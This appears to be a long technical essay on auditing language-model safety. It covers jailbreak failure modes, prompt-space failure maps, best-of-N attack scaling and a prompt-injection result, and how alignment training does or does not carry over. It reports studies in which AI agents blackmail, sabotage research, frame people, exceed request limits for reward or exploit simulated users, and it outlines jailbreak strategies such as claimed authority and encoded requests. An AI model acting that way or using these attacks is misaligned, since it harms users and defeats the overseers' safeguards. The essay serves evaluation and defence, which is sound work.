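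Sixteen categories and seven languages make 112 combinations, so testing each one with 300 prompts takes 33,600 answers. Testing in two rounds requires fewer answers. The first round uses 50 prompts per combination, or 5,600 in total, and the second uses 300 new prompts to retest each combination that had two or more failures. The first round would catch about 97% of the combinations with a true failure rate of 10%, and only about 9% of those with a rate of 1% would be retested.

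## Mapping failures across the space of prompts

Testing by category shows only how failures vary across the categories the auditor chose in advance, but the wording of a request can matter as much as its topic. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes this to two ways safety training fails. Under competing objectives, refusing a prompt conflicts with something else that training rewarded, such as following instructions, and the model does that instead of refusing. Under mismatched generalization, the prompt is unlike anything in the safety training but well within what the model learned in pretraining, so the model understands the request and answers it as if it had had no safety training.

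Mismatched generalization is a gap in what training covered, but competing objectives can defeat a refusal even on requests that the developer trained on heavily. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 complied with one request and Claude with none. But at least one of 28 jailbreaks worked on each model for every request. Claude resisted every role-play jailbreak, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of jailbreak still worked on all 32 requests.

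Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not fix either problem. Competing objectives come from what training optimizes, at any model size. Mismatched generalization can get worse, because a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read requests in one encoded format, whereas GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third. The developers keep their training data secret, so Wei and colleagues had to infer both failure modes from which attacks worked.

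*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) also describes failures in regions that training covers with too few examples to make the behaviour reliable. Failures may also come from a weak training signal, since a prompt can appear in training many times and still teach the model nothing.

### What one average hides

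The same attack success rate can result from different patterns of failure. If 5% of attempts on 1,000 harmful prompts draw a harmful answer, every prompt might fail one time in twenty, or 50 prompts might fail every time and the other 950 never. Those 50 might have nothing in common, or they might all be in the same unusual format, which would make the model unsafe for anyone who writes in that format.

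An auditor has to find out how much failure rates differ between prompts, and whether the prompts that fail are alike. Running each prompt twice is enough to estimate roughly how much the rates differ. If $f$ is a prompt's failure rate, the share of prompts that fail both times is the average of $f^2$, which equals the square of the average rate plus the variance between prompts. With an average rate of 5%, this share is 0.25% if all prompts have the same rate, and 5% if 50 of 1,000 prompts always fail and the rest never do.

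Refusal rates differ a great deal from prompt to prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each under varied sampling settings. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial help and full compliance. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the time. If every prompt had the same refusal rate, more than 97% of them would have received at least two kinds of answer in 20 attempts, but only 32% did.

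Instability also varied by topic. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers fall into the same class. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen assigned topics by keyword, so the boundaries are rough, but a few misfiled prompts are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

### A grid of failures

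*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) arranges prompts on a 25 by 25 grid, using two properties other than topic. The first is how indirectly the prompt makes its request, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical case. The second is how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an expert or administrator. A language model, GPT-5-Mini, scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on both.

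A search program started from 100 prompts about varied harms and spent 15,000 queries on each target model. It repeatedly altered a stored prompt, sent the new version to the target and placed it on the grid. The new prompt replaced the one already in its cell if it drew a more harmful answer. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 1 for ten kinds of harm, and the highest of the ten became the cell's score, with 0.5 as the threshold for harm.

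| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, of 625 | 394 | 227 | 452 |
| Cells above the threshold | 370 (94%) | 146 (64%) | 0 |
| Average score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At face value, the three models have different outcomes. Llama-3-8B is weak nearly everywhere, so its problem is serious but not uneven. GPT-5-Mini is even and stays below the threshold throughout. Only GPT-OSS-20B looks patchy. Its failures cluster among fairly plain requests with little or moderate claimed authority and among requests with the highest claimed authority, with safe cells scattered between them. Safety training presumably covers plain requests best, so missing training data is not the obvious explanation for failures on them.

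### Problems with the grid

Each cell keeps only its worst result, so a failing cell means only that at least one prompt there failed. A model that fails equally often everywhere can therefore look uneven. If GPT-OSS-20B's 15,000 queries had been spread evenly over its 227 filled cells, each cell would have received about 66. A 1.5% chance of failure on every query would then put about 63% of the cells above the threshold, almost exactly the share that Munshi and colleagues found. The failing cells cluster in certain areas, which counts against this explanation. But the search makes new prompts out of old ones, and that alone could produce some clustering.

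The coordinates are also uncertain. GPT-5-Mini assigned them, rewrote the prompts during the search and was one of the three targets, so any quirk in how it reads or writes harmful requests affects all three maps. Munshi and colleagues also report thin bands of low scores in Llama-3-8B's map, at authority levels near 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, and suggest that models recognize authority at discrete thresholds. Rounding could produce the same bands. A scorer that uses only multiples of 0.05 never fills the rows between 0.36 and 0.40, 0.56 and 0.60, or 0.76 and 0.80, and a plot that treats empty cells as low scores would show those rows as safe bands. Such a scorer could fill at most 441 cells, close to the 452 filled in GPT-5-Mini's map.

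The search left 398 cells empty on GPT-OSS-20B. Any of these could be weak or safe, so the true share of weak cells could be anywhere from 23% to 87% of the grid. Another search method filled 395 cells on the same model, so it reached at least 168 that the main search had left empty. Only 73 of its 395 cells (18%) were above the threshold, compared with 64% in the main map. The study's settings also include a minimum quality score of 0.05 for empty cells. If a prompt has to reach that score to enter an empty cell, the safest parts of the grid would stay blank.

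Percentages of filled cells can mislead for the same reason. Munshi and colleagues put a filter in front of Llama-3-8B that rewrote incoming prompts, and the share of filled cells above the threshold fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%. But the number of filled cells fell from 394 to about 117, so the number of failing cells fell from 370 to about 107. We can't tell from the percentage whether the filter made most of the grid safe or the search no longer reached it.

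GPT-5-Mini's highest score was exactly 0.50 under all four search methods that Munshi and colleagues ran on it. One method also stopped at exactly 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B, where the other four reached 0.97 or more. This suggests that the limit comes from the scoring, which the settings split equally between the judges' votes (safe or unsafe) and the probabilities they state. If a judge's confidence in a "safe" vote counts towards the score, a perfectly safe answer gets 0 for the vote and up to 0.50 for the confidence. An answer also gets 0.50 if one judge is certain it is harmful and the other is certain it is safe. GPT-5-Mini is safer than its map suggests if confident "safe" votes produced the 0.50 scores, and less safe if the judges disagreed. Reading a sample of the answers would show which explanation is right.

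Repeated runs on the same model can also give very different maps. Munshi and colleagues mapped five more models three times each, with 3,000 queries per run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 85 failing cells on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 128, with a standard deviation of 84.

These objections least affect the finding that Llama-3-8B is weak, since even randomly chosen prompts filled 33 cells, 30 of which contained failures. The finding that GPT-OSS-20B is patchy matters most for the question of uneven alignment, but it has the least support because the model's map depends so heavily on the search method.

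### Why success climbs slowly with more attempts

Repeated attempts on the same prompts give a measure of unevenness that needs no axes. If attempts are independent, a prompt with failure rate $f$ withstands $k$ of them with probability $(1-f)^k$. The share of prompts that fail at least once in $k$ attempts is therefore

$$A(k) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-f)^k\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a failure rate of 10% and half have a rate of 0.01%, so that the average is 5.005%. After 100 attempts,

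$$A(100) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.9^{100} + 0.9999^{100}\big) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.00003 + 0.99005) \approx 50.5\%$$

If every prompt had the average rate instead, the result would be 99.4%.

| Attempts per prompt | Half at 10%, half at 0.01% | All at 5.005% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 32.6% | 40.2% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 54.8% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 81.6% | 100% |

A test with one attempt per prompt can't tell these two models apart. With more attempts, the mixed model's high-rate prompts fail early. After 100 attempts, nearly all the prompts that have not yet failed are of the 0.01% type, so the average chance of failure on the next attempt has dropped from 5% to about 0.01%. The same happens with any spread of rates. The chance that a prompt with failure rate $f$ has not failed after $k$ attempts is $(1-f)^k$, which curves upwards as a function of $f$ when $k$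 is 2 or more. With unequal rates, the share of prompts expected not to have failed is therefore always higher than the average rate alone would predict.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results that fit this pattern. The security firm Gray Swan tested the model against strong prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model reads. The attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

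Real prompts have many different rates. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe them with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $f^{a-1}(1-f)^{b-1}$. When $a$ is below 1, many prompts have rates close to zero. Multiplying the density by $(1-f)^k$ only changes $b$ to $b+k$, so the average has an exact form:

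$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-f)^k\big] = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+k)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation holds for large $k$. The share of prompts that have never failed shrinks as a power of $k$, and ten times as many attempts divide it by $10^a$. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 4$, the average rate is 9.1%, and about 74% of prompts fail within 100 attempts and 89% within 1,000. A smaller $a$ means slower growth. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

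*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) had already shown that overall success follows a power law if and only if the rates near zero pile up in this way. In jailbreak data on 159 harmful requests, success on each request followed $1-(1-f)^k$, but the average over requests climbed much more slowly for most models. Llama 3 8B was the exception, with a success curve that rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded on it within the number of attempts allowed, so it had no group of near-zero rates to slow the average down.

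Feng and colleagues tested their model on 159 requests with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Using each request's observed rate as its true rate gave an error of 12 points, because this method predicts that any request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed.

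In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the fixed power. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of the failure rate roughly follows a bell curve, which makes extremely low rates rarer than they are under a Beta distribution. Biroli fitted this curve to two Qwen models' answers to 100 copies of each prompt, with each copy altered by random noise and answered 300 times. A separate run used 10,000 altered copies of each prompt, with one answer per copy. Beyond the first 100 copies, the fitted curve predicted the share of prompts still unbroken in that run to within a factor of about 1.2, while a Beta model fitted to 100 copies was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. With enough copies, neither curve describes the language model as a whole, because the result for any finite set of prompts comes to depend on the single hardest one.

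### Unequal rates before and after training

Biroli's fits include a rare comparison of a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with its finetuned version. Finetuning made the model much safer on average but much less even across harmful prompts. In the base model, a typical harmful prompt had a failure rate of about 49%, and prompts one standard deviation more or less prone to failure had rates of about 67% and 35%, a 3.7-fold difference in odds. In the finetuned model, the typical rate was 1.2% and the corresponding rates were 7.1% and 0.2%, a 36-fold difference in odds.

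With rewards of 0 or 1 and a KL penalty, the ideal solution would multiply the odds by the same factor on every prompt, leaving the 3.7-fold difference unchanged. The widening therefore suggests that something in Qwen's training worked better on some prompts than on others, but the comparison can't show which stage was responsible. Biroli also added noise, with a strength set separately for each model, so these are not the rates for plain prompts.

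The judge also makes mistakes. It flagged 4.4% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as unsafe, while a stricter judge flagged 0.3% of the same answers. In a human check, only 14% of the answers flagged by Biroli's main judge were actually harmful. Such errors add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers at random, 63% of prompts that get only safe answers will seem to have failed at least once in 100 attempts.

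### Comparing results at the same number of attempts

Attack success rates are comparable only when they are based on the same number of attempts per request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. For the 89% figure, a request in effect counted as a success if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the 31% figure was based on a single answer per request. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts.

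They also repeated part of that experiment on Llama 2 models. More random sampling left the average success rate of a single attempt near 20%, except at the highest settings. But it raised more prompts above a success rate of practically zero, so the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose. The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one method was behind another on single attempts but had overtaken it by 15. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other. Two prompt regions can switch ranks in the same way, so an auditor should rank regions at one attempt and again at 100.

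### Reading a map

The curve of success against attempts shows how much failure rates vary between prompts, but not whether the weak prompts resemble each other. Showing that they cluster requires a map of failure rates across the space of prompts, which needs a different design from a search for the worst cases.

1. Write the prompts for each cell without looking at the target's answers, and use the same number in every cell. A grid of 5 by 5 cells with 300 prompts each takes 7,500 prompts and gives each cell the precision of a good category test.

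2. Have two different models and a few people place a sample of the prompts. If they often disagree by more than the width of a cell, the grid is too fine.

3. Plot the failure rate in each cell, with its interval, and give untested cells their own colour.

4. Test for clustering. If 64% of cells fail and their positions are random, two neighbouring cells will be of the same kind about 54% of the time. A shuffle test like the one for categories shows how far above 54% the figure can rise by chance.

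5. Repeat the whole procedure with new prompts, and trust only the weak areas that appear both times.

A map shows only the dimensions on its axes, so topic, severity and language have to be balanced across the cells, as in a test by category.

A map also can't show why an area is weak. If a model fails when the writer claims to be an administrator, its safety training may have included few such prompts, or it may have included thousands whose effect was outweighed by training in following instructions. The reward model may have scored deference to administrators highly, or the prompts may have given no training signal. All four causes would look the same on the map. A developer can narrow them down by placing the training prompts on the same grid. If the weak area contains none, a coverage gap is the most likely cause, though good behaviour could have carried over from neighbouring areas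 and evidently didn't. If it contains many, the developer can then check the rewards logged for those prompts.

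## Testing whether alignment training carries over

A weak training signal in one region does little harm if training in other regions also improves behavior there, for example if refusals learned in English carry over to Swahili. When carry-over falls short, the result is what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. A developer can measure carry-over by leaving a region out of training.

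### The held-out-region test

A held-out region gives no training signal, so it shows what would happen to a region whose groups are all silent. The test needs three failure rates for the region: $f_{\text{start}}$ before the training run, $f_{\text{out}}$ after a run that leaves the region out, and $f_{\text{in}}$ after a run that includes it. The share of the improvement that carries over is

$$c = \frac{f_{\text{start}} - f_{\text{out}}}{f_{\text{start}} - f_{\text{in}}}$$

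If the three rates are 30%, 12% and 6%, then $c$ is 18/24, or 0.75, so training elsewhere achieved three quarters of the reduction that direct training did. A negative $c$ means training elsewhere made the region worse.

This ratio can mislead if the region's own prompts give no training signal. Training with them then produces much the same model as training without them, so $c$ is close to 1 even if both models still fail badly. The run for $f_{\text{in}}$ should therefore include demonstrations of good answers in the region, and the report should give $f_{\text{out}}$ alongside $c$.

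1. Hold out regions at several distances from the training prompts: a new wording, a new topic, a new language, and a new setting such as tool use.

2. Remove the region's prompts from the training data, including translations and close paraphrases. Earlier safety training stays in the model, so the test measures only what the new run adds.

3. Train a second control in the same way but without the safety reward. Any finetuning can change how safely a model behaves, and this control shows how much of the change comes from the safety signal.

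4. Test all the models on ordinary prompts, on prompts aimed at the behaviour, and on harmless prompts from the same region, to catch over-refusal.

5. Confirm that the trained regions improved. If they didn't, there was nothing to carry over.

6. Repeat each run with at least two more random seeds. With about 290 prompts per model, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 20%, but this allows only for chance in the choice of prompts. Hou's mathematics runs showed how much the seed alone can matter.

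With ten regions, holding out one at a time takes ten runs per seed. Holding out two or three unrelated regions together reduces the number of runs to four or five.

Prompts aimed at the behaviour matter because ordinary use may rarely trigger it. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, on an invented language. Its sentences described people, and its rules linked the details. For example, anyone called Bob had to be a builder. The share of pretraining sentences that broke the rules either stayed at 40% or rose from 5% to 80%. Supervised finetuning then used only sentences that followed the rules.

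After finetuning, both groups of models almost never broke a rule in 500 freely generated sentences. But on 250 prompts that each triggered a rule, the models pretrained on the constant mixture gave significantly more probability to completions that broke it. An auditor who read only the free text would have judged the two groups equally aligned. "Aligned" here means only that a model follows the rules, and these networks are far simpler than a chat model.

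### Two controls, two answers

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on tasks where breaking a stated rule increases the reward. In one of them, the API task, an agent has to finish computing jobs with its own machine and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The tools let it exceed the limit, which earns more reward because it gets more work done. Shen trained one copy of the model on the task reward alone and another with a one-point penalty whenever it broke a rule.

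On API tasks, the model trained with the penalty finished the job without breaking a rule in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% for the untrained model. This isn't evidence of carry-over between kinds of task, since API tasks were part of the training. The table adds tests that differ more from the training tasks. The first four rows use models trained on the API task and on Allocation, which involves dividing resources between periods. The last two rows use models trained only on Validation, where an agent repairs software and publishes a test report.

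| Test | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| API tasks, as in training | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| API tasks, separate limit for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Release tasks, evidence rules change midway | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| Release tasks, permissions change as well | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| Allocation, first set | 60% | 75% | 56% |
| Allocation, second set | 63% | 74% | 63% |

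*Share of attempts that broke a rule*

In the release tasks, the agent had to publish finished work with up-to-date evidence and approval, which none of its training tasks required. The best evidence that training carried over is the fall from 33% to 11% in the third row, which is probably not due to chance, even if the two attempts at each task are counted as one. The fall from 58% to 44% in the fourth row could be due to chance. Learning not to cheat on software reports barely improved the Allocation results.

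Shen mostly compares the penalty with task reward alone, which makes the carry-over look larger than a comparison with the untrained model would. In the third row, the gain measured this way is 36 percentage points. About 14 of those points only undo damage from training on the task reward, and the other 22 are improvement over the untrained model. On Allocation, the penalty lowered violations by 11 to 19 points relative to task reward alone, but by only 0 to 4 points relative to the untrained model.

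The first comparison isolates the effect of the penalty, because the two runs differ only in the penalty. The second shows whether the region became safer, which is what an auditor wants to know. Training on the task reward alone raised violations on most of the unfamiliar tests (middle column), which shows that bad behaviour can carry over too.

Shen also repeated the tasks with wider permissions, as a counterpart to harmless prompts. When the limit on requests was raised, the penalty-trained model used the extra requests it was now allowed in 94% of attempts on the API tasks, compared with 69% for the untrained model. It had therefore learned to follow the limit rather than simply to avoid outside requests. All these figures come from one trained model per condition, so training with another seed could change them.

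### Training on reasons

The largest carry-over comes from supervised finetuning on reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly finetuned Claude Sonnet 4, a large model whose size Anthropic doesn't publish. They tested it on three fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time on average.

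The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 invented dilemmas much like the test, in which the AI always declined the unethical option. They then used the same kind of dilemma with answers that also explained the ethical reasoning. They generated these answers by adding instructions to the system prompt, which they removed before training. In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI and asks for advice in an ordinary chat.

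| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

Training on the advice data matched the best result of direct training with 28 times less text. It also produced the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour in an automated audit of many other situations, where training on similar dilemmas helped less.

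The last row suggests that most of the advice data's benefit came from the quality of its answers rather than from its distance from the test. In the final step of writing that data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without this step, the data worked about as badly as the plain demonstrations. The distance does make the result better evidence of carry-over, because the model can't have succeeded by memorizing what to do in the kind of dilemma the test uses.

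Kutasov and colleagues chose supervised finetuning because it let them compare many datasets quickly. They report similar effects when they used the same prompts for RL with suitable rewards. For RL, the reward has to be higher for well-reasoned answers, and Anthropic's preference model at the time failed at this. When the researchers used its scores to select training examples, the results were worse than when they simply checked that the AI had declined the unethical option.

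### From chat to tool use

A model that uses tools can send emails, run code or change files, so its failures can do more harm than a bad answer in a chat. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the RL data for harmless behaviour was chats without tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough for earlier models used mostly for chat, but it didn't prepare Claude 4 for the agent dilemmas.

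Kutasov and colleagues tested a simple remedy using RL on the base model behind Sonnet 4, after some supervised finetuning. They kept the user's harmful requests the same, but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to some of the training prompts. The tools never helped with the request, and a human user was always present. With these prompts included, the model's behaviour on the agent dilemmas improved noticeably faster. The paper calls the effect substantial in the introduction, but "small but significant" when presenting the data. Because the tools and system prompts were changed together, it's unclear from the experiment which of the two helped.

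If adding unused tool descriptions changes the model's behaviour, then the model had linked its good behaviour partly to the look of a plain chat. Chat training does not always create this link. The advice data also consisted only of chats, yet training on it almost eliminated misbehaviour with tools, so whether chat training carries over to tool use depends on the content of the chats.

Good behaviour can also depend on the character the model is playing. In the research sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. Many products give the model their own name for it, so an auditor should repeat the tests under a few different names. To find which part of a tool-using setting causes failures, the auditor can also compare three versions of a test: the original chat, the same chat with unused tool descriptions added, and the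 same request in a task where the tools would work. If failures rise in the second version, the format alone weakens the effect of the training. If they rise only in the third, the model avoids harmful actions less reliably than harmful answers.

### Training on documents first

Developers can also try to influence carry-over before finetuning by continuing pretraining on documents that describe how an AI should behave. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on the largest dataset lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about blackmail. In a smaller, Haiku-class model, the benefit lasted through later RL on harmlessness.

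OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result for the same general approach. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about misaligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about aligned AI.

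The two results may conflict less than they seem. Anthropic's later RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, but reasoning training is not designed to do that. The documents also differed, since Anthropic wrote its own about one particular character and OpenAI took the misaligned documents from an earlier study. A developer who relies on this method would need to repeat the held-out test after the last stage of training.

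The documents a model was trained on earlier can also change what it learns from finetuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave both the same alignment finetuning. The models ended up with different values. Carry-over therefore depends on a model's earlier training as well as the finetuning data, so a developer can't assume that a dataset that worked on someone else's model will carry over as far on their own.

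### When training elsewhere makes a region worse

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied harmful requests that break off in mid-sentence, so that the model tends to finish the sentence before it refuses. They sorted these prompts into nine kinds and used supervised finetuning to teach an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse three of them immediately. The finetuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The model got better at resisting one of the kinds left out of training but became more vulnerable to most of the others, usually by a small amount.

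The training also produced a clear improvement in only one of the kinds it covered. Its failure on the kinds it didn't cover is therefore weak evidence about carry-over, because the model had learned little that could carry over. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned to refuse when a prompt contained a distinctive phrase and never learned what the harmful prompts had in common. The same training made Qwen3-4B produce harmful content more often. This model normally reinterprets a dangerous request as a safe one, and training it to refuse bluntly conflicted with that behavior.

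Training on acceptable answers can also cause misalignment in another region. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) used supervised finetuning on four models with three to eight billion parameters. One dataset had 1,000 questions and answers on subjects such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. After this training, the share of misaligned answers to questions about the treatment of men and women, for example at work, rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Training on answers that encouraged people to keep and share research data had a similar effect on questions about users' privacy, where the share rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

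The damage was narrow enough that a general safety check after training would have missed it. On a standard test for broad misalignment, none of the finetuned models gave more than 2% misaligned answers. After the larger Llama model was finetuned on the animal-breeding data, its share of dangerous answers about physical safety even fell from 20.9% to 11.7%. The same finetuning run made the model worse on another subject, although the training data contained no bad answers. Mixing in examples from the affected subject reliably prevented the damage, but mixing in general safety examples did not.

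These rates show that the effect can occur, but they don't measure how often it does. Bakman and colleagues had a language model write each training example together with a test question where the same behaviour would be wrong, and then made the questions more challenging. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. They also found the effect after training on Dolly, an existing collection of instructions and answers.

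Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) provide weaker evidence in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They report that known attack techniques succeeded far more often against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b when combined (71.4%) than when used one at a time (14.3%). They tested only 70 prompts in seven categories, and the two rates correspond to success in five categories and in one. They also did no training of their own and had no held-out control. OpenAI trained the model partly with RL, but the result can't show which combinations that training covered, or that better carry-over would have stopped the attacks.

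### What separates the successes from the failures

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This can be true alongside the results of the experiments on reasons, which come from the same company. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data and concentrated on the ones that worked. Their results show that strong carry-over is possible, while Lindsey describes what usually happens.

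*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a similar search, in which AI agents proposed and tested training methods for ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a new benchmark that the agents had not optimized, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the new benchmark measured the same failure as the ones the agents had optimized, so this is carry-over between settings that are more alike than advice in a chat and an agent's actions.

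The training algorithm doesn't explain the pattern. Supervised finetuning produced both the best result and the clearest harm. In Shen's RL experiments, training carried over to one kind of task but hardly to another. None of these experiments isolates the effect of DPO.

Model size does not explain it either. The clearest harm occurred in models with at most eight billion parameters, but Shen's positive result came from a model with four billion. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested size more directly in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used GRPO to train 11 models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users, half of whom preferred harmful advice or flattery. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but more when giving advice as a general assistant (+0.81).

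The 11 models already had safety training, so this experiment also tests whether earlier safety training holds up in a new setting. Scores on a jailbreak benchmark before the RL run barely predicted how the models behaved there, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.21. Sycophancy scores predicted behaviour in the advice setting, but not reliably in the other two. An existing benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for testing models directly in the new setting.

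The content of the training answers is a better-supported explanation. Adding reasons to otherwise similar examples cut misbehaviour from 15% to about 3%, whereas training on abrupt refusals hardly worked outside one kind of prompt. Variety in the training prompts also seems to help. Including descriptions of unused tools sped up learning, and Shen's models improved on unfamiliar tasks after training on two kinds of task but not after training on one. This comparison is only suggestive, because the unfamiliar tasks also differed between the two cases.

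A more general explanation is that behaviour spreads between prompts that the model represents similarly, whether or not the behaviour suits them. Bakman and colleagues found that finetuning moved the hidden states of the training prompts in a particular direction. The hidden states of test questions moved in a similar direction if they had resembled those of the training prompts before finetuning. Manually shifting a question's hidden state in that direction was enough to trigger the misaligned behaviour.

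A second experiment by Bruijns and colleagues supports this conclusion. They taught two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, then finetuned them to refuse one of these tasks. Networks that had learned both tasks in equal proportion used the same attention layer for both, and early in finetuning they also refused the task they should have kept performing. Only 22 of the 100 networks in this group had learned both tasks well enough to include. Networks that had started mostly with one task used more separate parts for the two tasks, and they mostly refused only the intended one. In a chat model, the same kind of overlap could help a refusal spread from English to Swahili, or from fraud requests to harmless questions about banking.

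This suggests a check that takes little compute and can be run before more demanding tests. An auditor can compare the starting model's hidden states on the held-out prompts with those on the training prompts, then test the least and most similar regions first. Good behaviour is least likely to carry over to regions unlike anything in the training data, and the wrong behaviour is most likely to spread to regions that are very similar but need a different answer. Similarity may predict less in ordinary safety training than it did for Bakman and colleagues, who built their training and test questions to resemble each other.

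## Separating a weak training signal from other causes

A weak training signal is one of six possible reasons why good behaviour fails to carry over to a region. The others are missing prompts, a wrong reward, interference, a competing objective and less effort by the developer. Checking for these causes can take as little as a count or a few hundred labelled answers, or as much as new training runs.

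Researchers should first rule out a fault in the safety test. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) scored the same answers from six models with 12 versions of the judge's instructions. The measured harm rate changed far more in some HarmBench categories than in others. If a region looks weak under one version and normal under another, people should label a sample of its answers before anyone looks for a cause in training.

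### Prompts missing from training

The auditor counts how many of the region's prompts appear in the demonstrations, the preference pairs and the RL data, using the same region labels as the safety test. The RL count should include only prompts that were used in an update, because a difficulty filter may have dropped others. If the region has about as many prompts as the regions where the model is safe, and its prompts resemble the test prompts in wording and severity, missing data is not the cause.

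Having few training examples on a topic doesn't prove that a weak training signal caused a model's failures there. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) left copyright questions out of a HarmBench test because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them. The paper suggests that the training data lacked good copyright examples, but also that the models' constitutions may handle copyright poorly. The researchers would have to add copyright examples and train again to decide between these explanations.

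### A reward that favours bad answers

Reward model accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. To measure it for a region, the auditor samples answers from the starting model, has people label them, and forms about 200 pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer to the same prompt. If accuracy is close to that of the safe regions, the auditor can rule out a wrong reward. If it is clearly below 50%, training has been pushing the model towards bad answers.

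A reward model's accuracy can differ a good deal between kinds of harm. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested five well-known reward models on 1,183 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Overall accuracy ranged from 84% to 92%. Four of the models scored lowest on discrimination out of the five risk categories, at 76% to 86%. The same four scored 90% to 96% on hazardous information. With only 161 discrimination pairs, a score of 76% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

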